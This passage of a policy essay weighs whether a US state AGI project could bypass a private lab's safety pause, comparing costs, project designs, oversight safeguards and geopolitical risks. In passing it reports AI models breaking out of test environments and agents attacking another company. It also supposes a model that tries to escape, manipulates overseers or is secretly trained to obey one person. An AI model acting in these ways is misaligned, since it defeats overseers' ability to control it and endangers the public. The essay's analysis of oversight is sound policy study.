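Private spending has overtaken this scenario. Three years at $244 billion a year comes to $732 billion, which is what the four companies expect to spend in 2026 alone. The sums aren't directly comparable, because the companies' total includes Amazon's warehouses, data centres abroad and chips that serve customers. A more careful comparison uses Klein's figures, which put American business spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre buildings at 2.5 percent of GDP, up from a stable average of 1.3 percent between 2009 and 2024. The increase of 1.2 percentage points is a rough measure of the AI boom inside the United States, and it is three times the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP.

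The two-year gain has probably disappeared too. A three-year programme that began in 2027 would finish around the end of 2029, about when Berg and Ho expected ordinary growth to produce a training run of that size.

Berg and Ho's estimate of the electricity needed, 7.4 gigawatts, also looks low. They list 40 percent utilization among their assumptions, but chips working at 40 percent of their top speed usually draw much more than 40 percent of their maximum power. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimates in *Financing the AI Buildout* that a one-gigawatt AI campus costs about $41 billion, so $732 billion would pay for about 18 gigawatts. Berg and Ho thought the 8.8 gigawatts of new gas plants already planned for 2027 could supply the whole project, but those plants could not supply 18 gigawatts.

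They also estimated that, even without new money, putting the country's AI chips under one organization would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power and bring progress forward by about a year. Rival companies are unlikely to pool their chips voluntarily, so the government could still contribute by combining them.

### Is AGI now mainly a matter of resources?

A crash programme makes sense only if money can solve the remaining problems. In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) call the period when this becomes true a "runway". They argue that the US government could have spent 40 percent of GDP on nuclear physics in 1932 and probably still not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody yet knew what to spend it on. By 1942 physicists had divided the problem into parts, such as enriching uranium and shaping explosives, that separate teams could work on at once.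 Levin and Maas say such a problem has a large "surface area".

Governments can misjudge whether they are able to build AGI. From 1983 to 1993, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, spent about $100 million a year on what people would now call AGI, long before anyone knew how to build it.

In 2020 Levin and Maas thought the field had probably not reached the runway. Part of their evidence was that no AI lab had funding of even a few billion dollars a year, although technology companies could easily have provided it. They reasoned that if a sprint could have reached AGI, someone in Silicon Valley would have been funding one. That evidence now points the other way. SpaceX, which owns the lab behind the Grok models, plans capital spending of $88 billion in 2026 and $278 billion on its Colossus data centres in 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за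 ИИ*, which relays a Financial Times report. Investors are betting heavily that computing power will lead to progress, though they can be wrong, as DARPA was.

The paper's other signals are mixed. Several labs are trying different approaches in parallel, and they can check results in mathematics and programming quickly. But another signal is a "production function", a formula for how much performance a given amount of money buys. Labs can predict perplexity fairly well from the size of a training run, but OpenAI's Pachocki doesn't know which abilities will appear at the next level.

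People also don't agree on which steps remain before AGI, or on what would count as reaching it. The Congressional Research Service makes a similar point about energy research. The Manhattan Project had to make a bomb and Apollo had to land people on the moon, but energy research after the oil crises of the 1970s had several conflicting goals, and most people consider it less successful. The US-China commission's definition of AGI is contradictory, so a programme to acquire AGI would need a better one before anyone could say it had succeeded.

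If AI systems start doing most AI research, the government's ability to build AGI without the cautious labs would grow very quickly, because it could then get research done by buying chips. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, warned in November that forthcoming models could automate AI research. Wang's company builds such models, though he presented this forecast as a danger.

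So the condition holds reasonably well for making models more capable, but much less well for making them safe, which is the problem a cautious lab would have stopped to work on. Nobody has a list of subproblems whose solutions would add up to a safe AGI, so it is unclear what an extra $100 billion for safety research would buy.

Levin and Maas also define a sprint as a project with 10 to 100 times the resources of existing ones, which they thought would be effectively beyond the private sector. Ten times SpaceX's planned spending for 2026 would be $880 billion, or nearly 3 percent of GDP, about seven times the Manhattan Project's peak share. We may therefore have reached the runway with little chance of a government sprint, because the companies are already spending so much.

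A pause could still make officials think the time had come for a government project. Levin and Maas suggest watching for unusual behaviour by people with inside knowledge and asking, "What do they know that we don't?" A lab that gives up revenue because it fears its next model would be a striking example.

### Three designs

To replace a paused lab's work, officials could set up a new state laboratory, form a consortium that includes the paused lab, or pay labs that are still willing to race to build AGI.

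| Design | Speed | Public cost | Influence left to cautious developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| New state laboratory | Probably three years or more | About $205 billion for the campus, plus staff and electricity | Little, apart from any staff who join |
| Consortium including the paused lab | Months to agree; pooling chips could then save about a year | Small if members contribute chips willingly, large if the state must compensate them | A vote, and perhaps a veto |
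| Contracts with willing labs | Almost immediate | $10 billion to $31 billion at the usual rate of subsidy | Almost none over the funded work |

The state laboratory's $205 billion cost assumes five gigawatts at Van Nieuwerburgh's $41 billion per gigawatt. That is about 19 months of funding at the Manhattan Project's peak share, and large secret projects tend to cost more than planned. The Manhattan Project's first budget was about $148 million, but it eventually cost $2.2 billion, about 15 times as much.

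xAI gives an idea of how quickly a new laboratory could catch up. Elon Musk founded the company in 2023, and when Berg and Ho wrote in July 2025, its Grok 3 was the largest training run they knew of. It got there in about two years, with no government hiring rules and an owner who could spend freely. A state laboratory would probably take longer. On the lead figures used earlier, the second American lab would overtake a paused leader after two months, so the state laboratory would open years after a rival had filled the gap.

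A consortium would start with working laboratories. Pham's plan in the Hamiltonian Journal could supply some of the rules. Under it, the government would pay members as they reached milestones, and the Pentagon would oversee the project. But members would have to give up chips that earn money to train a shared model, and their customers would not wait. Voluntary contributions have been small so far. AI developers have committed $2.4 billion of computing power to the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's science programme, according to Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026). That is about a third of one percent of the four technology companies' capital spending this year.

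A paused lab's influence would depend largely on how the consortium made decisions. If it had five members and decided by majority vote, the other four could start a training run over the paused lab's objection and still use its chips and knowledge. A veto would let the lab stop the run, but officials who had set up the consortium because of a pause would be unlikely to grant one. A right to leave with its staff and models would give the lab some protection.

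Paying willing labs is much cheaper because they are already spending their own money. The federal programme that subsidized chip factories after 2022 generally aimed to cover 5 to 15 percent of a project's construction cost. At that rate, five gigawatts would cost the public $10 billion to $31 billion. The comparison makes subsidies look like a better deal than they are, because the companies pay the rest and own what they build, but an official whose only aim is to keep American AI advancing might not mind.

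### What "bypass" would mean in practice

On these estimates, contracts are the cheapest and fastest way to bypass a paused lab. The government would therefore be more likely to fund the lab's rivals to keep racing than to build a laboratory of its own. It might not need to spend anything, since SpaceX's plan for 2027 would buy nearly seven gigawatts, at $41 billion per gigawatt, without any subsidy. If rivals are already expanding that fast, a grant might mostly pay for expansion they would have undertaken anyway.

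Subsidies might also push up prices. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in October that demand for the company's computing power still exceeded supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). With chips and grid connections scarce, a priority rating might help a favoured lab more than money would. It would cost the government almost nothing but take parts from other buyers, possibly including the paused lab.

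Government funding for labs racing to build AGI can turn into a government-run project. DARPA has no laboratories of its own, but its programme managers define research goals and choose companies and universities to pursue them. During the Second World War, the government paid for many factories that private contractors operated. If an AI agency worked this way, officials could own the data centre and decide which models to train there, while a willing lab supplied the engineers. The government would then be running an AGI project without a state laboratory or the cautious labs.

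The inference would fail if private money ran out. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together spent $45.2 billion more than they took in during the third quarter, according to Finance.ua. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the five largest spenders' capital spending to exceed their operating cash flow this year for the first time. If investors cut their funding, a willing lab might need the government to cover most of its costs instead of 5 to 15 percent. Contracts would then cost nearly as much as a state laboratory, and officials would have a much stronger claim to choose the goals.

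Paying a willing lab would also fail if every leading lab stopped, because none would be willing. The government could try to hire staff who disagreed with the pause and rent chips for them from cloud companies, some of which might welcome a new customer. Only in this case does a new state laboratory look like a natural choice, and even then officials might first offer a lab enough money to end its pause.

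### What a paused lab could still bargain with

The paused lab would still have its staff and its unreleased models, so it might demand safety conditions in return for helping the government. Its bargaining power would depend on whether another lab had comparable staff and models. Townhall credits unreleased systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic with solving hundreds of open problems in mathematics. If only one of them had such a system, its refusal to help would matter much more.

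This bargaining power would also shrink during a pause. Suppose a lab stops with an unreleased model four months ahead of its rivals' best. If the rivals kept going at their usual speed, officials would have good reason to negotiate with the lab in the first month but very little by the fifth. A state project takes longer than that to plan, so the lab would have the least leverage when officials were deciding whom to include.

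The cautious labs' staff could be a more lasting advantage. More than 1,300 lab employees have signed *Pacing the Frontier*, according to Townhall, and a consortium would need at least some people like them. But they can't stop their employer's rivals from taking a contract, and colleagues who disagree with the pause may take much of what they know to those rivals. If AI systems take over more of the research, the government will also need fewer of the people who stay.

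A paused lab also has bills to pay. *I Actually Do Think It Was A Coup* (Day, 2026), a hostile opinion piece, puts Anthropic's spending commitments at about $900 billion, compared with the $81.3 billion share sale it priced in November. The true figure might be lower, and the payments presumably stretch over many years. But a lab that owed anything close to that for computers it wasn't fully using would be under pressure to rent them out, and its rivals would be the most eager to rent them.

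A cautious lab's bargaining position would be strongest if officials wanted a consortium, needed something only that lab had, and asked for it early. The lab could then offer a model or a team in exchange for outside testing or a limit on the next training run. If officials would be satisfied with paying a rival, they would not need the lab's agreement, and it would have little to trade.

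## Would a state project be more cautious than the companies?

A pause that brings a state project closer does harm only if that project would be more dangerous than the private race it replaced. In the invented figures used earlier, a pause raises the chance of a state project by 2030 from 20 to 25 percent. Suppose the companies, left to themselves, have a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If a state project's chance were 10 percent, the extra five points would lower the overall risk by half a percentage point, and hastening the project would be a small argument for pausing. If its chance were 40 percent, the same five points would raise the overall risk by one percentage point.

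No government has openly run such a project, so the closest evidence is how officials and companies behaved in 2026. The White House was stricter than the labs about who could use new models, but it refused to slow down training, and the Pentagon tried to remove Anthropic's limits on military use. The labs stopped some training themselves, although OpenAI did so only after its agents had attacked another company. Judging by this record, a state project might guard its models well but build them too fast.

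### What a state could do better

A single project would have no American rivals to outrun. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) adds in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that it could keep to one set of rules about when to stop. A company may drop its own rules under pressure. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a clause in Anthropic's safety policy that let the company lower its safeguards if a less careful developer overtook it.

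One project also means fewer chances for something to go wrong. If five companies each had an independent 5 percent chance of losing control of a model, the chance that at least one did would be about 23 percent. But the companies use similar methods, so their risks aren't independent. If the danger comes from a flaw in those methods, a single project could be as likely to lose control of a model as the five companies together.

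The research organization Forethought doubts that ending domestic competition would help much. Its paper *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that teams inside one project can also race each other, and that competition sometimes improves safety. Rival labs look for faults in each other's models and publish safety research partly to look responsible. Regulation could also restrain several companies without merging them, though this argument looks weaker now than it did in 2024, because Trump has refused a general slowdown and the companies' September accord is voluntary.

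The security argument for a state project is stronger. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which found that without government help, labs may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing their models. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them. Forethought objects that it would also be a more tempting target, so China might attack it earlier and harder. A very large project might also be easier to break into, since every extra building and employee gives a spy another way in. The government could instead protect private labs without running them.

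A state project's clearest advantage is that a president could halt it with one order, without persuading several company boards or asking antitrust officials for permission. But the same president could order the project to continue when its scientists wanted to stop.

### Safeguards for a national project

Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to make a national project less dangerous, but doesn't say whether one is likely or desirable. She bases her seven proposals partly on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance.

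| Safeguard | How it would work |
|---|---|
| Reporting | Technical teams report at regular intervals, whenever the computing used for training grows by a set factor, and whenever a model shows a listed ability |
| Pause rules | Any member of the technical staff can stop a training run, and longer stops need more senior approval |
| Board | Technical experts have the legal power to block training or internal use of a model |
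| Audit and risk monitoring | One team checks the safety work, and another estimates the chance of a catastrophe |
| Geopolitics division | Separate staff track China's progress and plan for crises |
| Verification project | A national laboratory develops ways to check that countries are keeping an agreement to limit AI |
| Plan for automated research | The board approves limits on the authority of AI researchers and on how much they may speed up the work |

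Suppose an engineer notices that a model in training is trying to escape its test environment. The engineer would contact one designated person, who would stop the run. That person would not interact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The engineer might then have an hour to explain the decision to the compliance and risk teams. If they found the threat credible, the board and a senior official would hear about it within several more hours, and the board would decide when to resume. Toyota gives its assembly workers a similar power to stop the production line.

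Even without an alarm, the project would have to stop at several checkpoints, such as before a training run and before staff start using the finished model in their research. At each one, the technical team would present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is safe enough. Work would continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed.

Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, so a project that followed her rules would probably have to pause. She accepts that this would delay AGI. Her plan for a long pause is to tell China about it, ideally with evidence of the danger, and start work on a treaty.

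She warns that a project without enough caution and security "may do more damage to national security than the status quo". Her proposed board would be the safeguard most likely to prevent that, but also the hardest to get. She modeled it partly on the board that oversees safety at nuclear weapons facilities. That board has up to five members, no more than three from one party, and the Energy Department can reject its advice. She wants hers to have binding powers, which only Congress could grant. A president who started a project by executive order, as Trump did with the Genesis Mission, could leave the board out.

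She acknowledges that giving every technician the power to stop a run could also help a saboteur. A cautious project might accept that risk because a false alarm wastes only a few hours, but a project that measured success by the months it gained on China probably wouldn't. Her analysis doesn't cover the danger of concentrated power.

### Why a race could defeat its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman, two researchers on AI risk, replied to advocates of a Manhattan Project in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), a month after the US-China commission made its recommendation. They accept two assumptions behind the race in order to show where these lead. The first is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and the second is that governments understand this and act rationally to survive.

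If both are true, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence, because the finished system might be able to disable its nuclear weapons. It would have reason to attack before the project succeeded, perhaps with cyberattacks or a limited strike on data centres. The United States could avoid this danger in only three cases. China might not understand what was happening, but then there would be no reason to race. The project might stay secret, but that is unlikely when it needs enormous data centres. Or China might expect to win, but then the race would be so close that nobody would have time for safety.

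Better security doesn't solve the problem. The American lead disappears if Chinese spies can steal the project's work, but China has more reason to use force if they can't.

The same assumptions make losing control of the system more dangerous. A system that could defeat any army would be catastrophic if it stopped obeying its makers. It would also probably have to improve very suddenly to give one country such an advantage, since slower progress would give others time to catch up or interfere. Sudden improvement would leave researchers little time to check whether their methods of control still work.

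The best reply is that this argument applies only to superintelligence that arrives suddenly. Katzke and Futerman recognize that other kinds of AGI are different. A country might benefit from human-level AI mainly by spreading it through its economy, and its rivals could do the same. The commission's contradictory definition of AGI covers both cases, so its programme might or might not have the dangers Katzke and Futerman describe. An official could also think AGI was worth an expensive programme but not important enough for Beijing to risk a nuclear war over it.

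Private companies could also provoke an attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) says that powerful corporations are already financing several "AI Manhattan Projects". A state takeover would therefore increase an existing danger. The size of the increase depends on what Beijing already believes about the labs' ties to Washington.

### Restraint and the fear of cheating

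Katzke and Futerman disagree that countries are trapped in a prisoner's dilemma. They think superintelligence creates a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do so. In their illustrative numbers, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, the racer gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Read in the usual order, their table swaps those last two figures, but only this version fits their explanation.)

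Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. Restraint is then worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Restraint is better when *p* is greater than one ninth, so a country could hold back even if it thought the rival was much more likely than not to cheat. But the result depends on how much the two sides value mutual restraint. If it were worth 3 points instead of 10, each side would need to think the other was more than 50 percent likely to hold back.

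Another of their examples shows when a government would still be tempted to race. Suppose the United States thinks its own superintelligence has a 10 percent chance of escaping control. It also thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one if America doesn't, and considers that outcome just as bad. It would choose to build, because 10 percent is lower than 20. If inspections reduced the chance of China building one to 5 percent, the United States would do better to hold back.

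Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could find a superintelligence project because its data centres would be large and distinct from civilian ones. This is less convincing than it was in 2024, because companies now build enormous data centres for ordinary customers, and the same chips can run a chatbot or train its successor. Satellites can find the buildings, but checking what the chips are doing would require access that neither Washington nor Beijing may want to give. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. A state project that began because a private lab had held back would make a moratorium harder to reach, since Beijing would have just seen Washington override the lab's restraint.

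### Sabotage as a brake

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect rivals to sabotage any country's aggressive bid for AI dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival could start by secretly corrupting training runs and might eventually bomb data centres. It would have a reason to act whether it expected the project to succeed or to lose control of its AI, because either would endanger other countries. Wang had told Trump to win "the AI War" less than two months before making this argument.

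Two of their precedents concern attacks that never happened. The philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive strikes on the Soviet Union, and American officials in the early 1960s considered crippling China's nuclear programme. In both cases the rival got its weapons. These examples show that people consider preventive attacks when they fear a rival's new weapon, but are weak evidence that a government would carry one out.

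MAIM might even make a state project more careful. If officials expected an attack whenever they tried to get far ahead, they might move slowly and let rivals see enough of the work to reassure them. Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend clear warnings about what would trigger a response, more openness about data centres, and building those centres far from cities. But sabotage might lead to a military conflict, and officials might mistake an ordinary training failure for an attack.

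A conflict could also start over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war. Forethought suggests that China might blockade the island to slow an American project down.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also say that voluntary industry pauses cannot stop governments from seeking military power through AI. This may be true, but a pause could still affect how openly governments seek it. Beijing would more easily see a threat in a project that Washington announced as a bid for superintelligence than in a company's next product.

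### One project, fewer checks

Forethought is very unsure, but its best guess is that centralizing AGI development would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. A single project would have the only frontier models in the West and close ties to the president. Outsiders would have less access to advanced AI, since the project would not need to sell its models to keep up with competitors. Fewer independent experts would be able to notice if someone had secretly trained the AI to obey a particular person. A small group might then be able to use the AI to seize power.

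Katzke and Futerman add that a country racing to build AGI to protect democracy could lose its own democracy if it won. Whoever controlled a system that could defeat foreign armies could also use it at home, and a rushed, secret project would give the public little chance to object.

Companies concentrate power too, which is one of Aschenbrenner's reasons for wanting a state project. A well-designed project could also share its power. Forethought suggests limiting the project to early training and safety tests, then requiring it to give several companies access to models close to its best, which they could adapt and sell. It would be difficult to make the project keep to those rules once it had become powerful. Competing companies have a commercial reason to sell access, whereas a state monopoly would do so only as long as its rules required it.

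Whether centralizing is worth the risk also depends on how likely AI is to escape human control. To take invented figures, suppose a single project cuts that risk by a fifth but raises the chance of a coup from 5 percent to 10 percent. The cut is worth two percentage points if the risk of losing control starts at 10 percent, and ten points if it starts at 50 percent. If the two outcomes are equally bad, centralizing is worthwhile only when the risk of losing control is above 25 percent. Forethought puts the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent, which helps explain why it is more worried about concentrated power.

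The political scientist Rebecca Gibbons also worries about leaving such decisions to one person. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026), she compares the heads of AI companies with the US president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. Members of Congress have proposed limits on that power, and polls show that most Americans are uncomfortable with it. A state AGI project might give the president similar sole control over decisions now made by several chief executives.

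Gibbons thinks the nuclear comparison is useful as a warning about individual power but misleading in other ways. Nuclear weapons have no equivalent to publicly releasing a model that anyone can use and improve, and most of the harm she describes would come later, when people misused the model. A state project might have an advantage here, because it could keep dangerous models away from the public. But guarding a model from outsiders doesn't make it safe, because a model, unlike a warhead, can get out on its own, as OpenAI's models did when they broke out of their test environment.

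The Manhattan Project comparison is already influencing officials. Gibbons notes that Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. Gibbons wants to give the government time to deal with AI's dangers, and a crash programme would make that harder.

### Bostrom's alternative to state control

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes leaving AGI to one or more companies that sell shares widely, including to foreign governments and citizens of rival countries. The host government would regulate the companies and could stop unsafe development, but it would promise not to nationalize them. Bostrom thinks today's arrangement is roughly like this, and Anthropic's stock-market listing has since moved it a little closer to his model.

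He argues that this would be fairer than an American state project, which would exclude the 95.8 percent of people who live elsewhere. He also compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0, when everyone has an equal share, to nearly 1, when one person has everything. An American project would score about 0.96 even if every American had an equal stake, while world share ownership scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, a modest improvement. That improvement could disappear if founders kept most of the votes, and one of his illustrative share classes has 1,000 votes per share.

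The safety case rests on what Bostrom calls a "dual veto", in which the company and the government could each block a dangerous step. Foreign investors would also have something to lose if the project failed, which might make their governments less likely to sabotage it.

| Arrangement | Who can stop the work | Who can restart it | Main pressure to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private labs now | Each lab, for its own models | The same lab | Competitors and investors |
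| State project built for speed | The president | The president | Fear of China |
| State project with Hastings-Woodhouse's safeguards | Technical staff, the board or the president | The board | Fear of China |
| Bostrom's model with one company | The company or the host government | The company, if the government allows it | Shareholders and foreign rivals |

A dual veto would protect a company's pause, because a government that kept its promise could not end the pause by taking over the company. But Bostrom admits that if several companies were building AGI, another could continue when one stopped. He leaves open whether one company or several would be better. Making one company dominant could give it a longer lead to use for safety work, but it would bring back much of the danger of concentrated power.

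Keeping the government to its promise would be difficult. Bostrom suggests treaties, data centres in several countries, and even switches that would let a group of foreign governments shut down the company's computers if Washington seized it. Washington would probably reject such a switch if it thought those computers could decide a war, and keeping copies of a model in several countries would give spies more targets. Wide ownership may be most useful while AI still seems mainly commercial, because officials have more reason to break the promise once they think AI is a weapon.

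Bostrom also considers projects that several governments would run together. *The International AGI Project Series* (Forethought, 2026) explores this idea further, though Forethought describes most of the series as work in progress. Joint control would make the project less threatening to the countries that took part. Bostrom objects that it would be slow to set up and hard to protect from spies, and that countries could still run their own projects alongside it.

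### How Washington and Beijing could push each other

Governments can alarm each other without seizing their labs. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that each side sees the other's controls, even those short of nationalization, as signs of a military programme. Chinese analysts have taken the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as proof that Washington won't let a company's values limit the use of important AI. American analysts often assume that China's private labs already effectively belong to the state.

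A pause could start a cycle of misunderstanding between Washington and Beijing. Suppose an American lab stops, saying that its next model would be dangerous, and Washington then takes control of frontier development. Beijing might wrongly conclude that the Americans are building a weapon, tighten control of its own labs and stop them from releasing their best models. American officials might then mistake the missing releases for evidence of a secret Chinese AGI programme, and see that as a reason to go faster.

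The Cairo Review lists conditions that could lead Beijing to take tighter control, and they make this cycle plausible. One is an American lab crossing a dangerous threshold while China still depends on private firms whose interests differ from the state's. A crisis over Taiwan could have the same effect. Lab executives may add to the danger when they compare AI to nuclear weapons, because Chinese officials who think the labs already work closely with Washington may take the comparison as a statement of American policy.

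China may not take over its AI companies even if the United States does. It can already guide them through licences, state purchasing and access to computing power, and it needs their engineers to stay motivated. The Cairo Review argues that a nationalized Chinese lab could lose its best researchers and fall behind. Tighter control in both countries might therefore slow the technology down while making the two governments more suspicious of each other. It would be safer if they used the time to agree to warn each other about serious incidents, which the Cairo Review describes as more realistic than close cooperation.

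### A project founded to undo a pause

A state project's caution would depend mostly on its goal, who could stop it, and whether cautious researchers joined. A project that officials created to undo a lab's pause would start at a disadvantage on all three.

Managers of a state project meant to recover time lost to a private pause would count three months of extra safety testing as a failure, but the same delay could be a success if Congress had told them to find out whether anyone could build AGI safely. Forethought warns that centralizing development to beat China could make it politically harder for the United States to slow down at the most important moment, even if the project had given it a longer lead. By the same reasoning, officials who had told voters that a private pause endangered the country would find it awkward to announce their own pause.

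The officials who founded such a project would also be unlikely to share the lab's fears. Suppose an administration is equally likely to believe or dismiss the lab's warning, and that it would start a project 5 percent of the time if it believed the warning and 20 percent of the time if it dismissed it. If a project began, there would be an 80 percent chance that its founders had dismissed the warning. These figures are invented, but founders would be disproportionately sceptical whenever sceptics are more likely than believers to respond by building.

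Officials running a state project might become more cautious over time. They would see test results that the lab had never published, and the Trump administration has already become more worried about AI after learning what a new model could do. If the officials became worried, they could stop more easily than a group of competing companies could. This is the best argument that even a project that started recklessly could end up more cautious, but it depends on warning signs appearing while there is still time to act.

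A president who had just overridden one company's decision to stop would have little reason to give a new board the power to stop the government's project. Congress could require such a board before funding the project. That would be the clearest early sign that the project was more than a way around the pause, particularly if the board could keep a training run stopped against the president's wishes.

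Cautious researchers would have to decide whether to join a state project before they knew how much influence they would have. If they refused, the project would rely on people who thought the pause was a mistake. If they joined, they could improve its safety work, but they would also help it move faster and make it look more responsible.

The Manhattan Project is a discouraging example. Many of its scientists joined because they feared a German bomb, but almost all of them stayed after that danger had passed. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left in late 1944, when he learned that Germany had given up on building a bomb, and historians usually describe him as the only one to leave for reasons of conscience. In 1945, some scientists within the project argued against using the bomb on Japan without warning, and dozens signed a petition to the president. The government's panel of four physicists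 could only give advice, and the bombing went ahead. The physicists could object but had no power to stop the work, so cautious AI researchers who joined a state project would need the legal power to stop a training run.
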